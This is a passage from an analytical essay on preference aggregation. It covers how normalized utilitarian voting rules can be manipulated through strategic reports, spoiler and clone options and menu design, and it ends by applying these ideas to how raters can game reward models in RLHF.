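Under this condition, the rule can't guarantee that an option ranked first by a share s of voters wins with probability s + ε. With three options and ε = 0.1, the condition covers voters who value their second choice at 0.953 or more. If 80 percent of them rank an option first, the rule can't guarantee it a 90 percent chance of winning, and random dictatorship already gives it 80 percent.

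Restricting utilities in this way therefore helps least in the cases where random dictatorship loses the most welfare. A compromise matters for welfare when many people like it almost as much as their favourite, and those people would have an incentive to lie under a more decisive rule.

### A small chance of a check

Núñez and Pivato, in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, rely on what voters believe instead of what they want. They start with any deterministic rule, such as the Borda count, and add a random check, which they compare to a tax audit. With a small probability q, the check replaces the election, draws one voter and two options at random, and chooses the option that voter ranked higher.

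The check punishes a false ranking, because the liar may get the worse of two options. Lying can help only if one ballot can change the result of the ordinary election. If voters think this is unlikely enough, the risk from the check outweighs the possible gain from lying, so they rank the options honestly. The combined rule then chooses the same option as honest voting would with probability at least 1 − q. If the ordinary rule is relative utilitarianism, honest reports would secure at least 1 − q of the best total. This is consistent with the earlier ceilings, which apply to rules that keep people honest whatever the others report.

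The incentive to report truthfully is extremely weak, though. Suppose Ana is one of a million voters and q is 0.1 percent, so the rule checks her ballot with a probability of one in a billion. If she swaps A and B, a check has a one in three chance of comparing those two, in which case the lie lowers her utility by 0.4. Her expected loss is about 0.13 billionths of the difference in utility between her best and worst outcomes. If that difference were worth $10 million to her, the lie would cost her about a tenth of a cent.

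This incentive to vote truthfully is enough for someone who maximizes expected utility exactly, even if she thinks her vote has only a one in a trillion chance of changing the result. But even a slight enjoyment of tactical voting would outweigh it. Núñez and Pivato cite an argument that people won't bother to lie for a very small gain. By the same reasoning, they may not bother to tell the truth to avoid a very small loss.

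If the rule uses scores, Ana could misstate how much she likes B without changing her ranking, so the check must also compare lotteries. For example, it could choose between B and an even chance of A or C. If Ana had reported B at 0.3, the check would give her the lottery, worth 0.5 to her, instead of B, worth 0.6. If lottery probabilities come in steps of 0.1, the check can make reports honest to within about 0.1. But three options then give 435 pairs of lotteries instead of three pairs of options, so any particular comparison is much less likely to come up.

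The method also requires that the chance of a near tie shrink faster than 1/n as the number of voters, n, grows. This holds if voters are sure that one option leads by a fixed percentage and treat everyone else's vote as independent. It fails if they expect an even split, because the chance of a near tie then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. It also fails if they rely on polls whose error is a fixed percentage of the electorate, because the chance of a near tie is then proportional to 1/n, as is the chance of a check.

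Suppose the million voters use the Borda count, with 1 point for first place and half a point for second. Polls suggest that A trails B by 20,000 points, with a standard error of 30,000, and that C is out of the running. If Ana moves B to last place, she raises A's score relative to B's by half a point. This has about a one in 190,000 chance of making A win, so it raises her expected utility by about two millionths. With q at 0.1 percent, the check lowers it by only 0.2 billionths, about a ten-thousandth of what she gains. To keep her honest, the rule would have to replace the election with the check more than 90 percent of the time.

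## How can adding, removing or duplicating options shift a person's weight?

Even if everyone reports honestly, whoever draws up the menu can change the result. Suppose Leo values A at 1 and B at 0, while Mia values A at 0 and B at 1. Under relative utilitarianism, A and B tie. A chair can make A win by adding D, which is worth 0 to Leo and −4 to Mia.

| Menu | Leo's weight, A over B | Mia's weight, B over A | Totals |
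|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | A 1, B 1 |
| A, B, D | 1 | 0.2 | A 1.8, B 1, D 0 |

Mia's scale now extends down to D, so the gap between A and B takes up only a fifth of it. Leo's scale already ended at 0, so D doesn't change it. If D was on the menu from the start, a chair who prefers B can turn A's win into a tie by removing D.

Under plurality voting, a spoiler has to attract votes. *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2014) cites a newspaper report about a Republican operative who recruited drifters and homeless people as Green Party candidates to draw votes from the Democrats. By contrast, D gets no points from anyone, so the final totals don't show that it decided the result.

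An added option changes a person's weights only if they value it above or below every option already on the menu. If it makes their utility range five times as wide, it divides all their existing weights by five. An option that Mia loves can shrink her weights as much as one she hates, but it is riskier for the chair because it might win. If E is worth 5 to Mia and 0 to Leo, her weight on B over A again falls to 0.2, but she gives E the top score, and E ties with A.

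Adding an option can overturn even a large majority. Suppose 80 voters share Mia's utilities and 20 share Leo's. B beats A by 80 to 20 when they are the only options, but adding D makes A win by 84 to 80. In general, if B's supporters outnumber A's by k to 1, A wins when, for B's supporters, the utility gap between A and D is more than k − 1 times the gap between B and A.

If everyone prefers B to A, no change to the rest of the menu can put A ahead of B, because B has the higher weighted sum whatever the weights are. Otherwise, a chair with a free choice of options has a great deal of power. Suppose the chair can add an option that everybody likes least, and can choose how much each person dislikes it. The option gets 0 from everyone but shrinks each person's weights by whatever factor the chair wants. The chair can then make A win, or at least tie for first place, unless some lottery over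 the other options would be as good as A for everyone and better for someone. This follows from the fact behind Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem, that every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of utilities. In practice, chairs are limited to the options they can find.

### Removing an option that people like

Menton gives an example in which 15 voters score three candidates, here called F, G and H, from 0 to 2:

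| Voters | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

F wins with 14 points, against 12 for G and 8 for H. If the chair removes H, the last four voters' scores for G rise from 1 to 2, and G wins 16 to 14.

The chair can also eliminate H by holding the vote in rounds. Suppose F and H meet in a first round, and the winner then faces G. F beats H by 14 to 8, because G's four supporters see no difference between F and H. With H gone, G beats F in the final. Under ordinary range voting, F would win both rounds.

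Removing an option that has no chance of winning can also defeat a compromise. In the earlier electorate of 51 P supporters and 49 Q supporters, who all value R at 0.9, honest voters elect R. If the chair removes Q, P's supporters can no longer show that they like R almost as much as P. The weight each of them puts on P over R rises from 0.1 to 1, while the weight each Q supporter puts on R over P rises only from 0.9 to 1. P then wins by 51 to 49, the same poor result as in the earlier equilibrium with strategic voters.

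Menton argues that the difficulty of planning such changes offers some protection. Adding or deleting candidates to change the winner is NP-hard under normalized range voting, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In the proof, a spoiler may stretch the scales of several groups of opponents, but it also stretches the scales of some supporters, so the chair has to reach every group of opponents with as few spoilers as possible.

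This protects only against chairs with long lists of options to search. With ten possible additions, there are just 1,024 menus, and a computer can check them all immediately. The bigger obstacle for most chairs is that they don't know how every voter would score every possible candidate, as Menton assumes the chair does.

### Exact copies

Elkind and colleagues point out that a campaign manager may find it hard to predict how voters will rank an entirely new candidate, but that the effects of adding a clone of an existing one are much more predictable.

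Tideman (1987) tells the standard story in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*. When he was 12, he and Michelle were candidates for class treasurer. He nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If the 23 children who voted for the girls saw them as interchangeable and liked both better than Tideman, Michelle would have beaten him by 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

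The trick would have worked under unit-sum normalization, even with honest reports. Each of the 23 would have had to split one point between the two girls, giving each girl 11.5 points against Tideman's 13. Under range normalization, each girl would have received 23 points.

Exact clones never change anyone's weights under the range formula, because they leave the best and worst utilities unchanged. They can still change the odds when a tie is broken at random. If A and B tie and a copy of A joins them, a random draw among the three picks A or its copy two times in three. For the same problem under approval voting, Tideman suggests drawing voters at random and eliminating the tied candidates they don't approve of, until one candidate remains or the voters run out. If several candidates remain, a random draw among them does no harm, because no voter distinguished between them.

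### Why copies matter under variance normalization

Variance normalization depends on how a person's values are spread across all the options, so a copy counts as another option. Suppose five people value A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.5, and six people value them at 0, 1 and 0. The chair can put any number of copies of C on the menu.

| Copies of C | Each of the five: weight, A over B | Each of the six: weight, B over A | Ratio | Totals for A and B |
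|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.15 | 1.88, 2.36 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 2.31 | 1.22 | 3.61, 3.32 |
| 10 | 4.90 | 3.62 | 1.35 | 10.44, 7.65 |

B wins with one C, and A wins with two, although nobody's preferences have changed and C comes last both times.

A person's weight is the difference between their utilities for two options, divided by the standard deviation of their utilities across all options. For the five, C lies at the mean, so adding a second C lowers their standard deviation by 13 percent. For the six, C has the lowest utility, some way below the mean, so their standard deviation falls by only 8 percent. Duplicating C therefore raises everyone's weight, but it raises the weights of the five more.

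With k copies of C, the ratio between the two weights is √(2(k + 1)/(k + 2)). A wins when this exceeds 6/5, the ratio between the sizes of the groups. The ratio of the weights approaches √2, or about 1.41, as k grows. Copying C could therefore overturn a majority of seven to five, which would take 49 copies, but never one of eight to five.

The same reasoning covers any preferences. When the menu contains a very large number of copies of some option x, everyone's mean is close to their utility for x, and the formula in effect measures spread from x. A person's weight on A over B is then proportional to

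(u(A) − u(B)) / √(sum over y of (u(y) − u(x))²).

Copying x therefore favours people who place x between the options in contention and disadvantages people who place it far from the rest.

Copying an option can even hurt that option. If the chair puts two copies of B and one of C on the menu, A wins by 1.54 to 1.48. B's six supporters now have two options at the top and two at the bottom, which is as spread out as four options on a zero-to-one scale can be, and their weight falls to 2. (Counting all copies as one option would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide what is a copy.)

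### Which results about cloning carry over?

Under Tideman's broader definition, two or more candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them or level with one of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone doesn't change whether one of the clones wins, or whether any particular other candidate wins.

Range normalization fails by that definition. Suppose Leo values D at 0.9 instead of 0. He then ranks A first, D second and B third, while Mia ranks B first, A second and D third. A and D are clones in Tideman's sense because they are next to each other in both rankings. But options that are adjacent in a ranking can be far apart in utility, and D is still worth −4 to Mia. Adding D to A and B therefore still makes A win, with 1.8 to B's 1 and D's 0.9.

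Tideman notes a similar effect under the Borda count, where a candidate gains on its rivals when every voter ranks a new candidate immediately below it. The cause is different because the Borda count measures the distance between two candidates by how many others lie between them. Elkind and colleagues give an example with four voters. Three rank the candidates W, X, Y, Z, and the fourth ranks them Z, X, Y, W. W beats X by 9 points to 8. If three clones replace Y, each ballot gives two more points to every candidate ranked above Y. W and X both gain on the first three ballots, but only X gains on the fourth, so X wins by 16 to 15.

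That trick fails under relative utilitarianism if the clones are exact. The fourth voter's weight on X over W depends on how much she likes each of them, and adding copies of Y between them in her ranking doesn't change that weight.

Elkind and colleagues prove that cloning can help a candidate win under the Borda count, for at least one way of ordering the clones, if and only if there is no rival whom every voter prefers to that candidate. The "only if" half holds for every normalized sum, for the reason given earlier. For exact clones, the "if" half fails under range normalization, where they can't help anyone, and under variance normalization, where copies of C couldn't overturn an eight-to-five majority.

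A chair needs an extreme option to shift a person's weight under the range formula, but copies of existing options may be enough under the variance formula. Copies are hard to produce in an election for treasurer, but Elkind and colleagues mention software agents that vote on a joint plan and can easily propose minor variations of it. Lists of answers written by AI systems can be padded in the same way.

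### Options that decide for themselves

When the options are candidates, they choose whether to be on the menu, and a candidate who can't win may still run or withdraw to influence who does. In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) call a voting procedure candidate stable if, when everyone runs, no losing candidate could change the winner by withdrawing. They prove that with three or more potential candidates, any candidate-stable procedure that satisfies unanimity must be a dictatorship.

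The theorem concerns procedures that use only voters' rankings of the candidates who run. It doesn't extend to every rule that uses strength of preference, since ordinary range voting is candidate stable if voters keep their scores fixed.

Normalization removes that escape. Suppose three voters have the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. With only two options, the range, variance and unit-sum formulas all give everyone the same weight, so the majority decides. If A wins when all three run, B can withdraw and C then wins, because two of the three voters prefer C to A. If B or C wins, one of the losers can also change the winner by withdrawing. This holds however strongly the voters feel, so none of the three formulas is candidate stable.

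In the same example, a group that decides between two options at a time would choose A over B, B over C and C over A. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that any statistical normalization recalculated for each menu can produce cycles like this. They consider this a reason to reject such methods, though not necessarily a decisive one.

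A positive result about strategic candidacy does not carry over. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) reports that Brill and Conitzer studied candidates and voters on a line, under certain rules that elect any candidate a majority ranks first. In this setting, if voters are honest and no group of candidates can gain by changing whether they run, the winner is the candidate who would beat each rival in a one-on-one majority vote.

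The electorate of P and Q supporters is a counterexample for relative utilitarianism. P would beat either rival alone by 51 to 49, but R wins when all three run. If Q has the same tastes as Q's supporters, Q much prefers R to P and stays in the race, because P would win if Q withdrew. No group of candidates can do better by changing their plans. Q's strategic candidacy lets R, the compromise candidate, win, which suggests that a group shouldn't treat every candidate who can't win as a nuisance.

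A chair who needs candidates' consent to add or remove them faces much the same constraints. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* notes that earlier work found a strong relationship between the equilibria of these games and this kind of control.

### When people also choose their reports

Ana can get the result she previously got by lying if she adds an option to the menu instead. She values A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0, Ben values them at 0.2, 1 and 0, and B wins if both are honest. Suppose Ana proposes D, which is worth 0 to her and −2 to Ben. His weight on B over A falls from 0.8 to 0.27, below her weight of 0.4 on A over B, so A wins by 1.73 to 1.60 even though both are still honest.

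But Ben can undo this if he realizes that D can't win. He reports 1 for B and 0 for everything else, which restores his weight to 1, and B wins by 1.6 to 1. A strategic voter in a large group who expects a contest between A and B also puts a weight of 1 on that pair, whatever else is on the menu.

*A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) gives a related result for plurality voting. Strategic voters who start from honest ballots switch from candidates they consider hopeless to their favourite among the possible winners. In the equilibrium they reach, everyone votes for a possible winner, except in one special case where the remaining voters already like the current winner best.

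Honest people are therefore the most exposed to hopeless options. In the electorate of 100, D made A win although 80 voters preferred B. If six of those 80 had ignored D and put their full weight on B over A, B would have won. If 20 had done so, no added option, however bad, could have put A ahead of B.

Adding options that can't win also shifts influence from honest people to strategic ones on the same side. Take the earlier voter with evenly spaced utilities, whose two favourites are the only contenders. Under either range or variance normalization, lying doubles her weight on that pair when the menu has three options and multiplies it by at least nine when it has ten.

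Strategic voters can also counter the effect of cloning in the example. Under variance normalization, they report utilities for options that can't win halfway between those of the two contenders. If the six supporters of B claim to value C at 0.5, their weights match those of A's five supporters, and B wins no matter how many copies of C the chair adds.

This defence depends on knowing which options cannot win. If Mia thinks D has a real chance, her best report may give both A and B the top score, as described earlier. Her weight on B over A would then be 0, instead of the 0.2 from an honest report. A chair who can make D look like a likely winner, perhaps with a misleading poll, gains more from strategic opponents than from honest ones.

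Near-copies of a strong candidate can also lead strategic voters to elect the candidate they like least. Tideman notes that his trick could have worked under approval voting if every child had approved only of a favourite. Suppose 12 children value Michelle at 1, Charlotte at 0.95 and Tideman at 0, and 11 children value them at 0.95, 1 and 0. With honest reports on a zero-to-one scale, the girls get about 22.4 points each, and Tideman gets 13. But if the girls' supporters think the contest is between the two girls, they may score their second choice at 0 to help their first. If they all do, Tideman wins. This risk is sensible only if a near tie between the girls is more than 19 times as likely as one between Tideman and the second choice. The children could easily believe this after an honest poll put him more than nine points behind.

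## Can the menu be fixed so that nobody can move the scale?

If the rule compared A with B using only what people think of A and B, a chair could not shift anyone's weight by editing the menu. Economists call this requirement independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that a rule satisfying it must be a dictatorship if the rule also turns any set of individual preferences over three or more options into a consistent group ranking and puts A above B whenever everyone prefers A.

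Arrow's theorem is about rules that use rankings, but it extends to rules that use utilities if those utilities have no common unit. Suppose a rule may use only people's utilities for A and B to compare those two options, and Ana's are 1 and 0.6. Utilities of 1 and 0, or of 1 and 0.99, would represent the same preference between them. Her numbers therefore show only that she ranks A above B, and Arrow's theorem still applies. Sen proved this extension, as Börgers and Choo recount in explaining why relative utilitarianism violates independence.

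To see where the dictator comes from, take a group that always gets its way when all its members agree, such as the whole electorate. Split it into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the rule puts B above C. If it also puts B above A, the second part has prevailed against everyone else on that pair. If it doesn't, A is at least level with B and therefore above C, so the first part has prevailed against everyone else on A against C. By independence, whichever part prevailed will win the same contest wherever anyone ranks the third option, and a further step extends its power to every pair. We can split that part in the same way, and keep going until only one person, the dictator, remains.

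This argument applies to rankings of options whose outcomes are certain. Paul Samuelson conjectured that the theorem would also hold if the group's own preferences took the form of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (Schmeidler and Kalai, 1977) proved this for continuous rules and showed that it is false without continuity.

Dhillon and Mertens (1997), in *An impossibility theorem with von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences*, proved another impossibility result by combining respect for unanimous preferences with a version of Maskin's monotonicity, which roughly requires that a winning option keep winning if it loses no ground to any other option in anyone's preferences. Relative utilitarianism can violate this requirement. Suppose the menu includes A, B and D. Two people care only about B and a third cares only about A, so B beats A by 2 to 1.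 If the first two come to dislike D so much that it lies four times as far below A as A lies below B, their weight on B over A falls to 0.2, and A wins by 2.6 to 2 even though B is still their favourite.

### Why other options should count

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls imposing independence on ethical judgements "an unfortunate idea". Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, retell his example of five kindergarten children. Under x, four of the children each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth dies of an illness that y would cure. The four prefer x and the fifth prefers y, so their preferences alone seem to favour x.

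Peitler and Schlag scale these preferences by adding four options that are possible but not available. In each, one of the healthy children dies and everybody else gets 1,001 toys. Suppose a healthy child values the extra toy at a thousandth of the difference between living with 1,001 toys and dying. If we range-normalize over all six options, the four healthy children together put a weight of 0.004 on x over y, and the fifth puts 0.999 on y over x, so y wins.

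Dhillon and Mertens derived relative utilitarianism by weakening Arrow's axioms. Their main change was to drop the part of the independence axiom that requires the group's preferences to ignore how strongly people feel.

Peitler and Schlag find two separate demands in Arrow's framework. The first is to ignore people's opinions of options that are not on the menu. The second, menu-independence, is to keep the ranking of the remaining options the same when some options are removed. Together they imply that only opinions about A and B can affect the choice between A and B. Relaxing menu-independence as little as possible gives range normalization over the current menu. Relaxing the first demand instead gives range normalization over all possible options, the rule Dhillon and Mertens derived.

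Peitler and Schlag's proofs need more than twice as many possible options as people. Börgers and Choo need more than six times as many, and remark that there are probably many more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States.

### A universal menu

If everyone's scale covers all possible options, a chair can't change any weights by editing the ballot. Each option's total then stays the same whatever else is on the ballot, so removing a loser never changes the winner, and choices between pairs can't form a cycle.

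Whoever decides what is possible then has the power the chair had. Suppose the list of possibilities in the kindergarten example leaves out the fourth child's death. That child's scale now covers only the difference of one toy, so their preference for x over y has a weight of 1. The other three healthy children add 0.003, and x wins by 1.003 to 0.999. The omission has decided whether the fifth child lives, even though the fourth child was never going to die.

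A universal menu also makes lying more attractive. An ordinary vote between two options is strategyproof, but with a universal menu, people can lie about options that aren't on the ballot. Each healthy child could claim that having only 1,000 toys is as bad as dying, and x would win by 4 to about 1. Mia took a risk when she hid how much she disliked D, because D might have won, but she would take no risk if D were only on the universal list. When everyone lies in this way, a two-option ballot turns back into a majority vote.

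### Broad and narrow menus for ethical theories

A person who is unsure which ethical theory is right faces the same choice of menu. The theories take the place of voters, and the person's confidence in each theory is its share of the vote. Sen calls a scale narrow if it is set by the options in the current decision, and broad if it covers many decisions. Ted Lockhart proposed a narrow version of range normalization, which treats each theory's best available action as equally right.

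MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend the broad version in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They object that narrow methods produce cycles, but they give more weight to the objection that these methods ignore differences in stakes. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but a narrow scale gives every decision the same range under every theory.

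The same objection applies to people. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) mentions an example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in which a rich and a poor person face small gambles over a dollar. If the scale covers only these gambles, the dollar counts equally for both. If the scale instead covers all levels of wealth up to some limit, and both people value wealth by its square root, a dollar counts ten times as much for someone with $10,000 as for someone with $1 million.

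But the weights depend on the limit. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that if there is no highest possible income, people who always want more have no maximum utility to set equal to 1. Someone has to choose a cap. Suppose Ana values income by its square root, while Ben has no use for more than $100,000. Raising the cap from $1 million to $100 million cuts all Ana's weights to a tenth of what they were and leaves Ben's unchanged, even in votes that have nothing to do with income, such as where to have lunch.

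Remote extremes have this effect on every broad range scale. If one person can imagine something far worse than anyone else can, that person will have little say in everyday decisions. In a comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, one reader objects that the range formula lets wildly counterfactual possibilities determine behaviour.

MacAskill and colleagues' version is less exposed to this. They would equalize the expected range (or the expected variance) over all the sets of options a person might face, using fixed prior probabilities. Suppose Ana's utilities span 1 unit on nearly every ballot, but one ballot in a million contains a catastrophe that stretches the span to a million. Her expected range is about 2, so her usual weight falls only by half. If the scale always ran down to the catastrophe, her usual weight would fall to a millionth. But under their version her weight is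 no longer capped at 1, and if the ballot with the catastrophe comes up, she votes on it with a weight of about 500,000.

This method is hard to use because it requires knowing roughly where an option lies among all the options one might ever face. MacAskill and colleagues accept this. They want to say what makes a choice correct, and they leave open which rules people should try to follow in practice. That may be a good answer for a theory of ethics, but a committee needs a procedure that its members can carry out and check.

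### Fixed reference outcomes

A group could avoid listing every possibility by choosing two outcomes, a good one G and a bad one H, and giving everyone the same distance between them. A person's weight on A over B is then

(u(A) − u(B)) / (u(G) − u(H)).

Neither changes to the ballot nor remote extremes affect this weight. But people can exaggerate it almost without limit, because the difference between A and B may matter more to them than the difference between G and H. Suppose G is a free afternoon and H is an hour of overtime, and Ana cares half as much about getting A instead of B as about getting G instead of H. Her honest weight is 0.5. If she understates how much she cares about getting G instead of H by a factor of 100, her weight rises to 50. This has the same effect as multiplying her utilities by 100 under a plain sum.

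The formula also requires everyone to prefer G to H. It gives no usable weight to someone who is indifferent between them, and it reverses the votes of someone who prefers H.

The reader who objected to counterfactual possibilities suggested setting the value of $1 equal for all theories, but admitted that this could go badly wrong for a theory that places no value on dollars. Using a broad basket of resources instead would reduce that problem. The reader also noticed a problem for theories on which the money spent has diminishing returns. If such a theory gets less money, each further dollar becomes more valuable on that theory, so the formula reduces its weight. The theory then gets still less money, and may eventually get none.

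Fleurbaey and Zuber consider reference outcomes for dividing income. One existing proposal gives everyone a utility of 0 at the worst outcome and 1 at the poverty line. Let x be income as a multiple of the poverty line, and suppose Ana's utility is √x and Ben's is x. Near the line, an extra dollar raises Ana's utility about half as much as Ben's. The rule would therefore give the dollar to Ben just above the line rather than to Ana just below it, which seems to penalize her for being averse to risk.

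Another proposal is to give everyone's utility curve the same height and slope at the poverty line. With the line at x = 1, Ana's utility becomes 2√x − 2 and Ben's becomes x − 1. At a quarter of the poverty line, a dollar counts twice as much for Ana as for Ben, and at four times the line it counts half as much. If everyone is averse to risk, each person below the line has priority over each person above it.

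This method removes the best and worst outcomes from the calculation, but people can still gain by lying about their attitude to risk. Someone below the poverty line gains priority by claiming to be more averse to risk, and someone above it gains priority by claiming to be less averse. The method also needs a measurable good, such as income, and an agreed poverty line.

### Weights that copies have to share

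Under variance normalization, even adding an exact copy of an option can shift influence. A group can prevent this by assigning weights to outcomes instead of list entries. If C has a weight of one third and the chair lists it ten times, each copy gets one thirtieth, and nobody's mean or standard deviation changes.

Small weights also limit the effect of extreme options. An option with weight q at a distance d from a person's mean adds about q × d² to that person's variance. Suppose A and B share nearly all the weight equally, and a catastrophe lies 1,000 times as far below them as they lie from each other. If the catastrophe has a weight of one in a million, it lowers the person's normalized utility difference between A and B from 2 to about 0.9. Under the range formula, the difference would fall from 1 to about 0.001. But because the distance is squared, a catastrophe ten times as far away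 has the same effect with a hundredth of the weight.

Sharing weights among exact copies doesn't stop someone from padding the list with mixtures. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises the problem of distinctions that nobody cares about, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. Suppose Ana and Ben are planning a Saturday that is equally likely to be dry or wet. A plan consists of one of two activities for each kind of weather, so there are four possible plans. Ana cares only about what they do if it's dry, and Ben only about what they do if it's wet. Variance normalization over the four plans treats Ana and Ben equally.

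Now suppose someone points out that in wet weather the activity could also depend on a coin toss. This adds four plans to the original four, each giving Ben his preferred activity on half of the wet days. The new plans lie in the middle of his scale, so his standard deviation falls by 29 percent and his weight rises by 41 percent, while Ana's weight doesn't change. The new plans form two pairs of copies, but even if each pair counts as one plan, Ben's weight still rises by 22 percent. Under the range formula, adding these plans wouldn't change either person's weight.

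The group could set the weights by hand and give the new plans almost no weight. Whoever sets the weights then has the power the chair had before, because raising an option's weight has the same effect as adding copies of it.

### A neutral body

Each of these methods requires somebody to draw up a list, pick reference outcomes or set weights. A group could give this job to a neutral body, but it can't leave it to whoever makes the decision. Peitler and Schlag discuss a model that takes the set of relevant outcomes as given, and warn that a planner allowed to handpick this set could justify nearly any decision.

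The body can prevent some of this by publishing its list before anyone proposes options or reports utilities, so that nobody can tailor the list to the reports. But preferences are often predictable. If everyone knows from earlier votes that B's supporters dread D and A's supporters don't mind it, then including D favours A and excluding it favours B, whatever the body intends. A body that knows nothing about people's preferences has no reason to favour either side, but its list can still decide the result by accident.

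The body can't determine from the utilities which list is correct. Karni and Weymark, who adopt the zero-to-one scale as a moral judgement, take the set of outcomes as given. Fleurbaey and Zuber report that other advocates also defend the scale on moral grounds, claiming only that it is fair to treat people as if they enjoyed their best options equally, not that they actually do. The body would have to make a similar moral judgement about which list to use, and people whose preferences get less weight under that list may reasonably disagree.

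The body also has to decide how to score an option proposed after it has fixed the scale. Suppose the list contains only A and B, which Mia values at 0 and 1, and somebody then proposes D, which she values at −4. If the body lets her score D at −4, she has a weight of 5 on B over D, five times the maximum anyone can have on B over A. If it raises the score to 0, her ballot no longer shows that she prefers A to D. If it stretches her scale to include D, her weight on B over A falls to 0.2, so whoever proposed D was able to move her scale, which the fixed list was supposed to prevent.

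## Can users game an AI system that adds up their preferences?

Developers commonly train a language model on human feedback in two steps. First, they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that scores answers to reflect these choices. Then they adjust the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

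The reward model typically uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If a person's utilities for two answers differ by d, she picks the one she prefers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)) under this formula. A difference of 0.4 means she picks it 60 percent of the time, and a difference of 1 means 73 percent. The formula therefore supplies the unit that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities lack, but a rater can manipulate that unit by picking the same answer every time. Even if she barely cares which answer wins, the estimated difference then grows without limit.

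Whether this gives her more influence depends on how the developer uses the choices. The developer can pool everyone's choices and fit one reward model, or fit a separate model for each person or group and add up the scores.

### Pooled choices

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe pooling as the standard approach and prove that it can make it safe for raters to answer honestly. In their model, each question has two answers, and the trained system picks between them at random with the probabilities it has learned. On average, everyone's utility is the same as if the developer drew a rater at random for each question and followed that rater's choice.

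If honest raters always choose the answer they prefer, a false choice makes the system more likely to give the answer the rater likes less, and she gains nothing on other questions to make up for it. If honest raters sometimes choose the answer they like less, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, a rater can gain by choosing more consistently than she honestly would. The result also assumes that utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers, and that the training questions resemble those the system will face.

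Pooling achieves this by ignoring strength of preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the highest possible total utility when a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose. They also estimated preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers (the last from 2,387 people), and found that the loss was limited in all four cases. But they treated these choices as honest, so their results measure the utility lost by using a truthful rule, not how often people lie.

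Raters can gain by lying, however, if the system always gives the answer with the highest fitted score. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard training implicitly uses the Borda count. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the answer that wins the most comparisons gets the highest score. A rater can then turn a tie into a win for her favourite by falsely saying that a third answer is better than the favourite's rival, as Ana could against Ben under the Borda count. Training normally favours high-scoring answers without ruling out the others, so real systems fall between these two cases.

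### Adding up separate reward models

To account for strength of preference, a developer can estimate each person's utilities separately and choose the behaviour with the highest total. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method of this kind is not strategyproof, and neither is MaxMin-RLHF, which aims for the best outcome for the worst-off person.

In their example for the sum, with names added, Ana cares only about humour and Ben only about detail. One answer has half a unit of each, and another has three quarters of a unit of humour and no detail.

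| Ana's report | Total for the mixed answer | Total for the funny answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likes humour, doesn't mind detail (honest) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Likes humour, dislikes detail equally | 0.50 | 0.75 |

By claiming to dislike detail, Ana gets the funny answer and raises her utility from 0.5 to 0.75. Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Ana can easily tell this lie by choosing the funny answer more often. Her true preference for it is 0.25, so she would honestly choose it 56 percent of the time. Choosing it 68 percent of the time would make the difference look like 0.75. Range normalization over these two answers would cancel the exaggeration and produce a tie, but with a third answer, Ana could again gain by misreporting where the middle one falls between the other two.

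Without normalization, one labeler among many can do great damage by lying. In a worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, this labeler strongly disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The others have no reason to report a preference about that feature, so nothing offsets the lie, and total utility can fall almost to zero.

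They then prove that any strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best total utility in the worst case. For example, random dictatorship achieves only about 1/k in Lee's earlier case, where everyone has a different favourite and only one person cares noticeably about the result.

This bound depends on allowing some people to have far more at stake than others. With three options and welfare measured as total range-normalized utility, the mixture of random dictatorship and the quadratic lottery described earlier guarantees about 66 percent of the maximum welfare, even in a large group. So a system that normalizes doesn't have to lose a factor of k to keep users honest.

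### Taking the median

As a remedy, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating how much weight each labeler puts on each feature and taking the median weight for every feature. Their method then chooses the behaviour that does best under a cautious estimate of these medians. If Ana already likes humour more than the median labeler does, claiming to like it even more doesn't move the median.

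For this to work with several features, they assume that the system can vary each one independently within fixed limits. Real features can conflict. For example, an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. When the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate, the best behaviour maximizes each feature with a positive median weight and minimizes each with a negative one. This is equivalent to a majority vote on every feature, which explains why exaggerating doesn't help users.

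With limited data, labelers can still gain a little by lying. The limit on this gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler, provided each labeler's comparisons cover the possible behaviours well. The loss of average utility is at most of order

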